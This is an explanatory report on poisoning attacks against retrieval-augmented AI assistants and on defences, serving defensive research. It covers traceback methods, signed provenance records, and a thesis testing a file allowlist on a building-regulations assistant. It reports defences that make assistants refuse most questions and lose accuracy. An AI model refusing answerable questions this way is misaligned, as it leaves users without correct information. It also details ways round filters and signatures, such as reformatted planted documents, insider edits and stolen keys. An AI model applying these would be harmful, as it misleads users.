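| Either one, marking whole chunks | 2–7% | 5–24% | 93–98% | 76–95% |

The last row is a poor measure of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, because even a perfect method for finding chunks would score badly on a test of finding phrases. The adapted versions are a fairer comparison, and RAGCharacter clearly beat them.

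However, the test suited RAGCharacter in two ways. First, it seems to have counted only the false answer as the true phrase. A PoisonedRAG text is malicious throughout and has about 40 words, yet marking all of it gave an overlap of only 7% on Natural Questions, so the true phrase must have been about three words long. Second, RAGCharacter reports one phrase found by matching the text of the wrong answer and another found by masking, and the published scores are for the first. None of the seven rival methods was a plain text search for the wrong answer, so it's unclear how much the replays added. In the refund example, such a search could have picked the warranty.

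As Cui and Liu describe them, all five attacks also add whole passages to the store. An investigator who finds such a passage can simply delete it. The tests don't include a false phrase in an otherwise legitimate document, the case where a method like RAGCharacter is most needed.

The scores also leave out answers that didn't match a planted one. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions, so its high scores, including overlaps of 93% to 100% on Natural Questions, come from few cases. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may work better on attacks that state the false answer openly, and that it mostly assumes one or a few unbroken phrases caused the false answer. A false impression built up over several paragraphs would be harder to trace.

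### TRACE, ContextCite and TracLLM

TRACE, the detector by Chen and colleagues that runs before the assistant answers, also works at the level of words. It measures how sensitive the model is to each token, a word or piece of a word, in a retrieved text:

influence(token) = ‖∇ log P("Yes, the answer is:" | text)‖

The gradient ∇ measures how much a tiny change in the token's embedding would change the probability that the model continues with that fixed phrase. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each text, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur across texts. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring token in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if influential tokens still recur.

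Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model can't run TRACE on it. But TRACE is fast. With more sensitive settings than the balanced ones, it took about one second per question on two open models and nine seconds on a third, and it detected 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks across the three. It identified at least part of the attacker's false answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70% of the time on HotpotQA.

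TRACE's false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, then in 10,000 questions TRACE with the balanced settings would catch about nine of the ten attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screening step.

Unlike TRACE, general methods for explaining a model's answers don't need several texts to agree, so they could also find the single edit to the returns page. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the input and measures how probable the original answer remains each time. It then fits a linear model that gives every sentence a weight. In one example from the paper, 32 of these runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences. For the returns chunk, the second sentence should get a large weight and the other two weights near zero.

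Like RAGOrigin, ContextCite needs answer probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. When an attacker had hidden an instruction in the input, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source over 95% of the time. It did worse in RAGOrigin's tests.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by scoring groups of texts, discarding the low-scoring groups and splitting the rest until single texts remain. For a closed model, it can compare the wording of the answers instead of their probabilities. With five PoisonedRAG texts among 50 retrieved texts, TracLLM found 79% to 89% of them, against 74% to 83% for ContextCite, and took 96 to 144 seconds per answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cuts the time to about ten seconds by using attention weights, internal numbers that show how strongly a model connects each word of its answer to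 the words before it. If the original model is closed, AttnTrace substitutes an open one, and the result depends on the two models processing the text similarly.

### Why an influential text may be harmless

All these methods measure how much a text contributed to an answer, and a correct text contributes to a correct answer in the same way. In 40% of TRACE's false alarms with balanced settings, the words it flagged matched the correct answer. By default, TracLLM returns five texts, however many the attacker planted. With one planted text per question, it found that text 92% of the time, but at least four of the five texts it returned were harmless.

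A text can also cause a wrong answer without anyone attacking the system. The TracLLM paper gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, which once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce based on a joke on Reddit. Tracing the answer would lead to the joke's author, who had no reason to expect a search engine to repeat it as advice.

The text may even be true. For example, the assistant might misread an accurate warranty. ContextCite should still point to the warranty, because it looks for the source that caused the assistant's statement, whether or not that source supports it. An investigator has to read the source to see whether it does.

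Ordinary faults are common enough that poisoning shouldn't be the default explanation for a wrong answer. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, examined 1,500 runs of five open-source RAG systems without planting any faults. At least one stage went wrong in 37% of the runs. Of the 357 runs with incorrect answers, 71% had a fault before the model started writing, such as the retriever missing the relevant chunk.

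Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, try to separate harmful influence from useful influence. Their filter removes each retrieved text in turn and scores it higher if the answer changes or the model becomes more certain. It then discards the highest-scoring text. No attack succeeded in their tests, but the tests used simple rewrites of correct passages and did not yet include PoisonedRAG.

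The filter could also discard true text. Suppose the model receives both refund periods and correctly answers "30 days". Removing the false text leaves the answer unchanged, while removing the true one changes it to "180 days". Under the published formula, the true text would probably get the higher score, so the filter would discard it.

To decide whether "180 days" is false, the company needs to check something outside the model, such as the signed-off policy or the manager responsible for it. Deciding whether the change was malicious is harder, because a typo and a deliberate change can produce the same text.

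### What a replay needs

To replay an answer, a company must have logged the full input, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation, along with the answer, the model's version and settings such as the one that controls randomness. Chunk identifiers can't replace the full input because the text behind them can change. To trace the marked words to an edit, the investigator also needs the file version behind each chunk and access logs from the same period.

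Naveed and colleagues log the input and output of each stage, from rewriting the question to writing the answer. Their logging program sits between the RAG system and the outside services it calls, so a company doesn't have to change the system's code.

At 20 kilobytes per prompt, Lilli's 500,000 monthly prompts would take about 10 gigabytes a month, so storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. A bigger concern is that the log would contain copies of confidential passages, so it needs access rules at least as strict as those for the original files.

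The format of the logs also matters. In a simulated attack described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a keyword search for one safety check in plain text logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Logs with fixed fields and links between events correctly showed which document was poisoned and the chain of events that followed.

If the model has changed, the investigator loses part of the evidence. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that saves each response under a hash of its prompt, so a replay can return the saved response without calling the model. This reproduces the original run exactly but doesn't help with masking, because a masked prompt has a different hash and no saved response. The investigator has to send it to a working model.

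When the provider has withdrawn the old model, the investigator can try the unmasked input on its replacement. If the replacement answers correctly, there is no error for masking to remove. If it makes the same mistake, masking can show which words mislead the new model, but this is only indirect evidence about the old one.

A changed index is less of a problem if the company saved the full input, because RAGCharacter doesn't repeat the search. Without the saved input, the investigator has to retrieve the chunks again and may get different ones. The system may also have cut the documents in different places since then. This can affect the results because a chunk boundary can split a poisoned passage and make it less likely to be retrieved, as *Confundo* (2026) points out.

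A successful replay also doesn't prove that a repair will work, because the replay uses only the saved input. Correcting the returns page changes its embedding and possibly its rank, and another chunk with the wrong number could be retrieved instead. Cui and Liu didn't test this, so the company still needs the rebuild and the repeated question from Eric's checklist.

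## RAGShield: signed documents and trusted sources

RAGShield, an April 2026 design for government agencies, checks files when they are uploaded, whereas traceback methods such as RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter start from a wrong answer and trace it to a text. RAGShield accepts a file only with a signed provenance record, so every file in the store is tied to a particular secret key before anyone can retrieve it. In the main test, no attack on the full system succeeded. But insiders who altered existing files, instead of adding new ones, succeeded 17.5% of the time.

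### What a signed record contains

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with the data to produce a short code, and anyone with the public key can check that the code matches the data. Producing a matching code without the secret key is practically impossible.

For the appliance company's real refund policy, a RAGShield record might look like this:

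| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Fingerprint of the policy file | Reveals any change to the file |
| Source | Customer service department | Gives the file's origin |
| Trust level | Official policy | Affects the file's rank in searches |
| Key | Number of the department head's key | Tells the system which public key to use |
| Time | 12 January, 10:15 | Dates the approval |
| Signature | Code computed from the other fields | Reveals any change to the record |

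If an attacker changes "30 days" to "180 days" in the file, its hash no longer matches the record. They can put the new hash in the record, but then the record's signature is no longer valid. An unsigned list of approved hashes, like the one in the test on UK building regulations, would also reveal the change, but only if the attacker couldn't edit the list.

Two of these fields, the trust level and the time, need extra care. If uploaders choose their own trust level, a malicious one can claim the highest level and sign it, so the company should look the level up in its own list of keys. The time is also easy to fake, because anyone can set a computer's clock back before signing. An independent time-stamping service prevents this by adding the time and its own signature.

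### Borrowing from photos and software

RAGShield borrows from two existing standards. The first comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and covers photos, video and sound. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest, which is a signed set of statements about where the file came from and what has happened to it. The program that checks the manifest accepts a key only if an approved issuer has signed a certificate linking that key to its holder. According to C2PA (2025), the list of issuers used to be internal and unofficial, but any organisation that meets the published requirements can now join it.

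A manifest is extremely hard to forge but easy to remove. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, a paper on using such records as legal evidence, therefore calls provenance necessary but not sufficient when an attacker can strip or replace the manifest. People can still share a photo that has lost its manifest, but RAGShield rejects documents that have lost their records, so stripping a record gains an attacker nothing. An insider can still replace a record by copying someone else's text into a new file and signing it with their own key.

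The other standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), covers software. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the package that users install. An attacker can interfere at any point. SLSA's *Build* track sets three levels of protection. Level 1 requires a record of how the package was built, mainly to catch mistakes. At level 2, the hosted platform that built the package also signs the record, which protects against later tampering. Level 3 requires a hardened platform to protect against tampering during the build.

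A RAG system has a kind of build process too, because it turns a file into chunks and embeddings. A signature on the file protects only the input to this process. An intruder with write access to the database, which CodeWall reported having at McKinsey, might change a chunk afterwards without touching the signed file. SLSA's level 2 is meant for the equivalent problem in software, so a company that copies the idea should sign the chunks as well as the files.

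Neither standard covers whether the contents are good. SLSA's *Security levels* excludes the trustworthiness of developers and the quality of their code from its scope. A package can have a perfect build record and still contain malicious code that its own programmer wrote.

### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using hashes to detect changes and keeping a signed, append-only database of where data came from, in which people can add entries but can't alter old ones. The aim is to prevent any single party from manipulating the data undetected, including an insider who changes a policy and then deletes the log entry.

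The agencies also recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their own change. On the returns page that six employees edit, the first version containing the false phrase would then have a signature as well as the name of the account that saved it.

Much of the guidance was written for model training. For example, it advises aborting a training run if the database's certificate fails a check, then auditing the whole database. The nearest equivalent in RAG is probably to stop updating the index and keep serving the last version that passed, if the company has one.

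Outside sources are harder to handle. According to the guidance, some large web datasets point to expired domains, and an attacker can sometimes buy enough of these to poison a dataset for as little as $60. A RAG system that trusts certain domains has the same weakness, as Eric pointed out. A key is better here, because buying a domain doesn't give the buyer the old owner's secret key.

According to an explanation the agencies quote, content credentials, the signed metadata that C2PA developed, cannot by themselves show whether content is "true".

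### From upload to ranking

RAGShield first checks each file's signature and rejects unsigned or forged files. When it cuts an accepted file into chunks, each chunk inherits the file's source and trust label, so an investigator can trace a suspect chunk directly to the key that signed its file. This solves a problem from the original refund case, where the overnight copying job appeared as the uploader of all 10,000 files, but only if files are signed before the job copies them. If the job signs them, all 10,000 files have the same key.

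The system then ranks chunks by similarity multiplied by trust:

score(*q*, *c*) = similarity(*q*, *c*) × trust(*c*)

Suppose the company gives its official policies a trust value of 1.0, manufacturers' documents 0.8 and files from other departments 0.6 (all numbers in this example are invented). Someone has used the buyer's key to sign a false refund policy, which the system labels as a purchasing document. A customer asks about returns, and *K* is 3.

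| Text | Similarity | Trust | Score | Rank by similarity | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False policy, 180 days | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 1 | 5 |
| Real policy, 30 days | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 2 | 1 |
| Warranty terms | 0.76 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |
| Return shipping | 0.74 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 4 | 2 |
| Gift cards | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 5 | 3 |

The false policy drops from first place to last, and the model never receives it. Since similarity can't exceed 1, no purchasing document can score above 0.6, however well an attacker words it. The real policy is therefore safe from an attacker who holds only the buyer's key.

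The outcome also depends on *K*. If the system retrieves five texts instead of three, the model receives the false policy again. If the attacker has the key belonging to the head of customer service, the false policy gets a trust value of 1.0, scores 0.94 and returns to first place. RAGShield can also exclude accurate texts from honest employees. For example, a warehouse worker's note about a delivery problem could lose its place to a gift-card page, as the warranty terms did here.

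Showing the trust labels to the model and letting it decide instead may not be enough. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models could detect a contradiction between retrieved texts and still act on the poisoned claim. In their system, separate AI agents extract claims from the retrieved texts and check them against each other, and the model that writes the answer never reads the texts. This design cut attack success by 92.4% compared with an undefended system.

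The inherited labels also need protection, since an intruder who can edit a chunk can probably edit its label too. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing the embeddings themselves, which currently have no provenance system of their own. This is harder than signing a file because different programs can store the same numbers as different bytes, so the paper defines a standard byte format to sign.

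RAGShield's last main check compares each new file with established ones. If a new policy gives 180 days and the existing one gives 30, the system can block the new file even if its signature is valid. A genuine policy change also contradicts the existing file, so if the company extends the period to 60 days, someone with authority has to confirm that the new file is right and retire the old one. The check can't help with the first document on a subject, because there is nothing to compare it with.

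### Results on 500 passages

The test used a store of 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions.

| Test | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Full system, main test | 0% |
| Signatures alone, insiders with valid keys | 8–11% |
| Insiders altering existing files | 17.5% |

With no successes in 200 questions, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The result against outsiders is also unsurprising, because the system rejects unsigned files by design, so an outsider without a key can't add a file unless the software has a fault. The insider results are more informative. The 8–11% success rate shows that checking signatures isn't enough when the attacker has a valid key.

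The 63 attack documents would make up 11% of the combined store. The share was far lower in the PoisonedRAG experiments, where even the smallest store was more than 5,000 times as large. A small store probably makes contradictions easier to find. In a large company, old drafts, regional exceptions and policies for different products would often contradict each other, and the check would require many more human decisions. The test doesn't show how well staff would handle them.

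The test also simulated the signatures, so it provides no evidence about lost keys, expired certificates or employees who leave their keys on unlocked computers. It simulated the rival defences too, which makes the comparison with them weak, because a simplified copy of a defence may perform worse than the original.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested another layered defence, which combined a filter for new documents, a ranking that takes trust into account, and a vote among three language models. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The researchers then adapted the attack by changing the formatting of the planted documents, which got all 500 of them past the filter. This attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% on a system with no defence.

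The later layers failed together because they all relied on the same poisoned texts. RAGShield similarly depends on keys. Someone with a highly trusted key can pass the signature check, rank well and get a reassuring label on every chunk. Only the contradiction check does not depend on the key.

An insider who alters an existing file can avoid that check too. Suppose the head of customer service opens the real policy, changes 30 to 180 and signs the new version. The old text that would have contradicted it is gone, and because the new version has the correct source and the highest trust level, ranking by trust helps the attacker.

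A later version of RAGShield tries to catch such changes by extracting numbers from documents and comparing them with other sources. Comparing embeddings would hardly work, because changing a tax deduction by $50,000 left a similarity of 0.9998 between the old and new texts. In a test on US tax publications, the new version caught all 430 altered figures, but the test used only figures that appeared in at least two passages. If the refund period appears only in the refund policy, the company has no second source to compare it with. In a separate test, unusual ways of writing a number got past the system in 43 of 139 attempts.

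### Does signing half the files halve the risk?

The RAGShield paper also argues on theoretical grounds that attack success is proportional to the share of the store that is unsigned. This matters most while a company is introducing signatures, since reviewing and signing 10,000 old files takes time. If the argument is right, signing 90% of the files removes 90% of the risk.

PoisonedRAG's results make this doubtful. Suppose an attacker submits five texts for one question, and each has an independent chance *u* of getting into the store. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 48%, 76%, 84%, 90% and 100% of the time with one to five planted texts in the model's input. The expected success rate is the sum of these rates, each weighted by the chance that exactly that many texts get in:

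expected success = Σ C(5, *n*) *u*ⁿ (1 − *u*)⁵⁻ⁿ × success(*n*)

This assumes that the retriever picks every planted text that gets in. Here is how the estimate compares with a proportional fall from 100%:

| Chance that each text gets in | Proportional fall | Estimate from PoisonedRAG's results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% |

If each text has a 10% chance of getting in, the attacker succeeds more than twice as often as the proportional rule predicts, because one or two texts are often enough. The attacker can also submit more texts, and with 20, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%.

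Real attackers would do even better, because they don't choose a folder at random. Suppose 9,900 of the appliance company's files are signed and the other 100 are in an old supplier folder that the assistant still searches. Someone who can write to that folder can put all five texts there. Few of the signed files are about refunds, so they hardly interfere. Under the proportional rule, the attack would succeed about 1% of the time, but without some other defence, it could work nearly as well as if nothing were signed.

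As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the share of planted texts among those the model receives matters more. Mohanty and colleagues had expected their defence to work until half of the retrieved texts were planted, but on Natural Questions the limit was about 21%. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time when one in five retrieved texts was planted, and 42% of the time when two in five were.

Ranking by trust can reduce that share if unsigned files get a low enough trust value. A company that is still signing its files should therefore prioritize the subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and exclude unsigned files from searches on those subjects. For example, signing the refund policy and related pages would protect customers more than signing thousands of old press releases.

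### Should finding the culprit count as defence?

RAGShield also counts traceability as a security benefit, because an insider who signs a poisoned file leaves evidence pointing to their own key. This could deter some employees who would risk an anonymous edit.

But the record doesn't correct any answers. If 300 customers read "180 days" before the company notices, identifying the signer the next morning leaves all 300 with the wrong information. It would be clearer to report both the share of attacks that change an answer and the share that investigators can trace to the right key. If every attack changed an answer and investigators traced them all, both figures would be 100%, and readers could see from the first that the system hadn't prevented any of the attacks.

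The deterrent also works only on people who sign with their own keys. A thief who signs with the buyer's key has less to fear from a good record, because the record points to the buyer. If the company takes a valid signature as proof of guilt, it might even investigate less carefully than it would have without signatures.

### A key is not a person

*Witnessd* (2026), a paper on proving how someone produced a document, explains that a person's signature proves that they have the key and vouch for the contents, but not that they wrote them. Even this assumes that nobody else has the key. A valid signature proves only that someone or something with access to the key signed this exact file.

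Since version 2.0, the C2PA specification has used "actor" only for software and devices, not for people or organisations. According to C2PA's security guidance, a file can still include a statement about a person's identity, but how reliable that statement is depends on the separate identity system behind it.

In an office, how reliably a signature identifies the person behind it depends on where the signing key is stored. If a server holds the key and signs whatever a logged-in user uploads, an attacker with a stolen password can produce a valid signature. Stolen access tokens, as in the Salesloft Drift case, could have the same effect. A key on a physical device that requires a touch for each signature is much harder to misuse remotely. Even then, the owner may approve a file without noticing that one number has changed.

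### Nikon's revoked certificates

A key can also produce misleading signatures without anyone stealing it. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera, including a service that signed photos under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode signed an image taken by another camera that had no certificate. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

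Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. An online checking tool accepted the signature. The camera had made the signature with its own key, but it had never photographed the scene.

Later in September, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued in the nine days between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their existing images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email. Photographers who had used the camera honestly lost their proof too, because a checker could not tell their signatures from ones obtained with Horshack's method.

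The revocation didn't take effect everywhere. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools didn't look up revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting the images. When Horshack forced the lookup, his images failed the check. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

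### Revoking a key in a document store

Suppose a company learns that a thief has copied the head of customer service's signing key, which has been used on 800 files over two years. Revoking the key stops the system from accepting new files signed with it. If the system also rejects the old files, it loses all 800, including the real refund policy, and the assistant can no longer answer many ordinary questions. If it keeps them, any poisoned files the thief has already signed remain in use.

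With trusted time-stamps, a revocation under C2PA's design can be limited to signatures made after a certain time. If the company knows that the theft happened on 1 March, it can keep the files with earlier time-stamps and review the rest. The time-stamps have to come from an independent service, or the thief could backdate a signature to February. Limiting the revocation this way wouldn't have helped Nikon's customers much, because the fault was in the software that introduced Nikon's service, so there was no earlier safe period.

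Often the company won't know the date of the theft. It then has to compare the 800 files with backups or ask the departments responsible to check them. Automatically signing them all again with a new key would be quick, but would also give the thief's files valid signatures. Giving each employee a separate key reduces the work, because revoking one affects fewer legitimate files than revoking a key for the whole department.

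The signed records make the review easier to organise, because one search for the old key lists every file that needs checking. The search also has to cover the index. If RAGShield checked signatures only at upload, chunks from a revoked file could stay in use, as the revoked refund policy did in Eric's test, and keep their old trust labels.

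## UK building regulations: a list of approved files

RAGShield depends on signing keys, which take work to issue and protect. A company can get some of the same protection from a list of approved files and their hashes if its system ignores any file that isn't on the list. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), Yingyan He tested such a list on an assistant for UK building regulations.

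The list kept planted chunks from reaching the model without measurably reducing accuracy. But material from unlisted files still reached the model, because the system had already extracted facts from those files and stored them separately.

Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and thresholds on 4 October 2026, before the first attack, which ruled out choosing them to suit the results.

### Chunks and extracted facts

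The assistant ran on LightRAG, an open-source system that stores chunks and also builds a graph from them. A language model reads each chunk, lists the things it mentions and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. When several chunks mention the same thing, LightRAG merges their descriptions. The model that answers a question receives both chunks and descriptions.

In the refund case, the real policy and the planted one both mention the refund period. LightRAG might merge them into one description that isn't in any file, saying that customers have 30 days, or 180 under an updated policy.

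The store held two official volumes, which yielded 850 chunks, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. Most of the 150 test questions have a number as their answer, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and 93 of them concern life safety. The assistant answered each question three times, and an attack on a question counted as successful if it worked in at least two of the three answers.

### The four attacks

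The first attack copied PoisonedRAG's format, with the false paragraph written like a regulation. It planted five passages per question and succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%).

The second attack targeted the graph. Its passages took something that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and made a false claim about where a rule applies. Yingyan He had predicted that it would beat the first attack, but it succeeded on 22 questions, compared with 33 for the first. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it isn't strong evidence that the graph is harder to poison.

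In the third attack, three fake notices each announced a 2026 amendment. One lowered the guarding height at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the original rule. None counted as a successful attack, because they also gave the true value as the old rule, and the scoring program marked ten of the 18 as correct. A builder who followed the answer about roof edges would still put up a barrier 100 millimetres too low.

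In the fourth attack, the attacker rewrote the planted passages to get past particular defences. This worked no better than the second attack, but the attacker never used feedback from the defences to improve the passages, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

The assistant's confidence did not help identify wrong answers. In a separate run, the model rated its own answers from 1 to 5. Of the answers to targeted questions that it rated 5, only 12% were fully correct.

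### Why the attacks succeeded less often

PoisonedRAG originally succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 22% here. Retrieval wasn't the obstacle, since every answer cited the planted passage even when there was only one per question. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that single PoisonedRAG texts succeeded 43% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-flash, while single passages succeeded only 11% to 16% of the time here on a close relative, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

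Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The earlier experiments usually counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the false value. In this experiment, the answer also had to contain none of the correct values, and some questions have several. One asks for three stair widths, so an answer with two correct widths and one planted width counts as a failed attack. With five passages per question, all the correct values disappeared from about 60% of the answers, but the attacker's value replaced them in only about a quarter.

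In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) scored the same answers in two ways to measure how much the scoring method changed the results. With one PoisonedRAG text per question on HotpotQA, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it. With five texts, the figures were 96 and 77.

The building-regulations assistant could also pass 20 chunks to its model, so five planted passages couldn't fill the input as they did in the PoisonedRAG experiments. When Dahal and Xiong retrieved ten texts instead of five, the number of replies containing the false answer fell from 96 to 78.

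The graph might offer some protection too. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphRAG under Fire* that PoisonedRAG succeeded 57% to 63% of the time on LightRAG, against 70% to 97% on plain RAG. They suggest that the model extracting the facts can omit or correct a false claim. But their own attack, which planted false relations shared by many questions, succeeded up to 98% of the time on graph-based systems. Yingyan He's graph attack adapted this method but left out the claim that the false information was more recent, which was the part of the cover story that had mattered most in the original tests.

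In the building-regulations test, the graph is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates. With the graph switched off, the assistant answered 53 of 75 targeted questions correctly, so the text attack can't have succeeded on more than 22 of them, or 29%. With the graph on, 60% of the answers to the same questions lacked the correct values, so the graph may have made the damage worse. However, the test without the graph asked each question only once.

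### What the list blocks

The list records the name and hash of each official file. When LightRAG ranks chunks for a question, those from a listed file with a matching hash get a trust score of 2, and those from an unlisted file get −1. These scores kept planted chunks out of the 20 that reach the model. In one run, about 55 planted chunks per question were among the candidates, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted file.

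Yingyan He combined the list with two other defences. The graph check compares relations with a table of official values and removes any that contradict it. In the answer check, a second model compares each sentence of the answer with the cited sources, and the system withholds the answer if that model can't confirm it. The table shows how the eight on/off combinations of the three defences did against the graph attack on 72 questions. The combinations were not tested against the text attack.

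| Defences | Attack success | Questions refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% |
| File list | 2.3% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% |
| File list and graph check | 1.9% | 1% | 84% |
| File list and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 69% | 7% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

The file list doubled the share of correct answers without checking any content. The graph check made no measurable difference, because it covered only about half the questions and the attack could work without contradicting an official number.

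On a store with no planted files, the list didn't change accuracy, although the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 4.6 percentage points. This is expected because every chunk in such a store has the same trust score. The filter also had a rule against chunks that one search method ranked highly and others missed. When that rule used a different graph search, accuracy fell by 32 points, so a company with a perfect hash list can still lose good answers because of the filter's other rules.

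### Facts that have lost their source

A harder test is a genuine document that nobody has added to the list yet. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the store and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered three correctly without the amendment, 17 with the amendment in the store but not on the list, and 16 once it was on the list.

The filter failed to keep out the unlisted amendment, which is the only reason it seemed to have no drawbacks. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had distinctive wording that was easy to recognise in the model's input. That wording appeared in the graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16, and never in the chunks. The descriptions had no record of which file they came from, so the filter couldn't check them.

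Poisoned text can take the same route, though there is less evidence for this. Yingyan He captured the full input for two poisoned questions, three times each, and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions every time, but never in the chunks. With the file list on, the attack still succeeded in five of 216 answers, and those five cited no planted chunk. Nobody has measured how often this happens across all 150 questions.

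This removes the link between text and document that tracing depends on. An investigator who checks only the retrieved chunks will find approved files and may blame the model. With the full input, a method like RAGCharacter could find the false words in a description, but the description isn't linked to a file. Even a list of all the chunks that contributed to the description might not show which one supplied the 180 days.

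Deleting the poisoned file is also more complicated, because a merged description depends on every chunk that went into it. In *Lightfoot*, Allu (2026) deleted 10% of the documents from a store of 11,402 passages. LightRAG had to rewrite the affected descriptions, which took 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours. Allu's system keeps a separate description for each chunk, so it took 14 seconds and no model calls. The result matched a fresh index of the remaining documents. Only five of the 17 open-source graph systems Allu reviewed could delete a document.

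A quicker clean-up can leave most of the invalid material searchable. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) built a graph from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of which journals had retracted. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted abstracts reduced the share of searches returning invalid material from 32.2% to 28.0%. The remaining invalid material was in merged entries, inferred relations and summaries.

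Rebuilding the graph without the bad file removes the file's influence, but an investigator can't find the poisoned descriptions by comparing the graph before and after the rebuild. The model's output is partly random, so when Choudhary built a graph twice from the same abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted abstracts changed only 6,248.

Choudhary proposes having the model record its sources as it writes each item. When one list of sources covered a whole summary, these records were wrong about two thirds of the time, nearly always because they kept text that had lost its support. They were right 88% to 100% of the time when each sentence had its own record. For the merged refund description, a sentence-level record could identify the planted policy as the source of the 180 days. But because the model writes the record, an investigator should check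 it against the file.

### A poisoned file or a genuine amendment?

Extending the list to cover the graph would close the gap, but the assistant would then not use the real amendment until somebody approved it, and its score on those 20 questions would probably fall from 17 to about three. A hash shows only whether a file is identical to an approved one, so it can't distinguish a poisoned file from a genuine but unapproved amendment.

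Someone therefore has to decide which new files are genuine, sometimes quickly, because an amendment takes legal effect on a fixed date. Approving an amendment too early can also cause errors. On two larger stores that contained genuine amendments and no planted files, the assistant answered one of five questions by presenting a rule as current before it was in force. To a user, that error looks much like the result of a fake notice.

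The thesis recommends checking new files before the system indexes them, through a process that requires a login and keeps a log. The system never extracts facts from a rejected file, so the file can't add any to the graph. The log also records which account approved each file, which the hash list does not. If someone has stolen that account's credential, though, the log is as misleading as a record signed with a stolen RAGShield key.

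### Refusals that count as failed attacks

With all three defences combined, the attack success rate was zero, but the assistant refused 80% of the poisoned questions and answered only 17% correctly, compared with 42% with no defence. The usual attack success rate does not show this drop in correct answers because it counts a refusal as a failed attack.

The answer check caused nearly all of these refusals. It also reduced accuracy by 58 to 74 percentage points on questions that nobody had attacked. In the main test, it never identified a contradiction and withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them. LightRAG cites whole files instead of passages, so the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A check that used the exact passages might refuse far less often.

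Other defences may have the same problem. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of RobustRAG, the voting defence, on 200 ordinary questions, and it stopped before combining any answers on 86 of them. They also tested detectors that make the assistant refuse whenever the retrieved texts look suspicious. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, the two best detectors each blocked 59 of the 60 replies containing the false answer. With five planted texts per question, they blocked none of the 96 such replies, because the planted texts filled the input and no longer stood out from the others.

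A success rate can also make a defence look worse than it is. In tests with single planted texts on HotpotQA, a simple search found the false answer in 60 of 100 replies both with and without TrustRAG. But many of the defended replies mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it, and the judging model found that endorsements fell from 35 to 11. It is unclear whether TrustRAG's replies remained useful, because the judging model couldn't determine whether 147 of its 200 answers to ordinary questions were correct.

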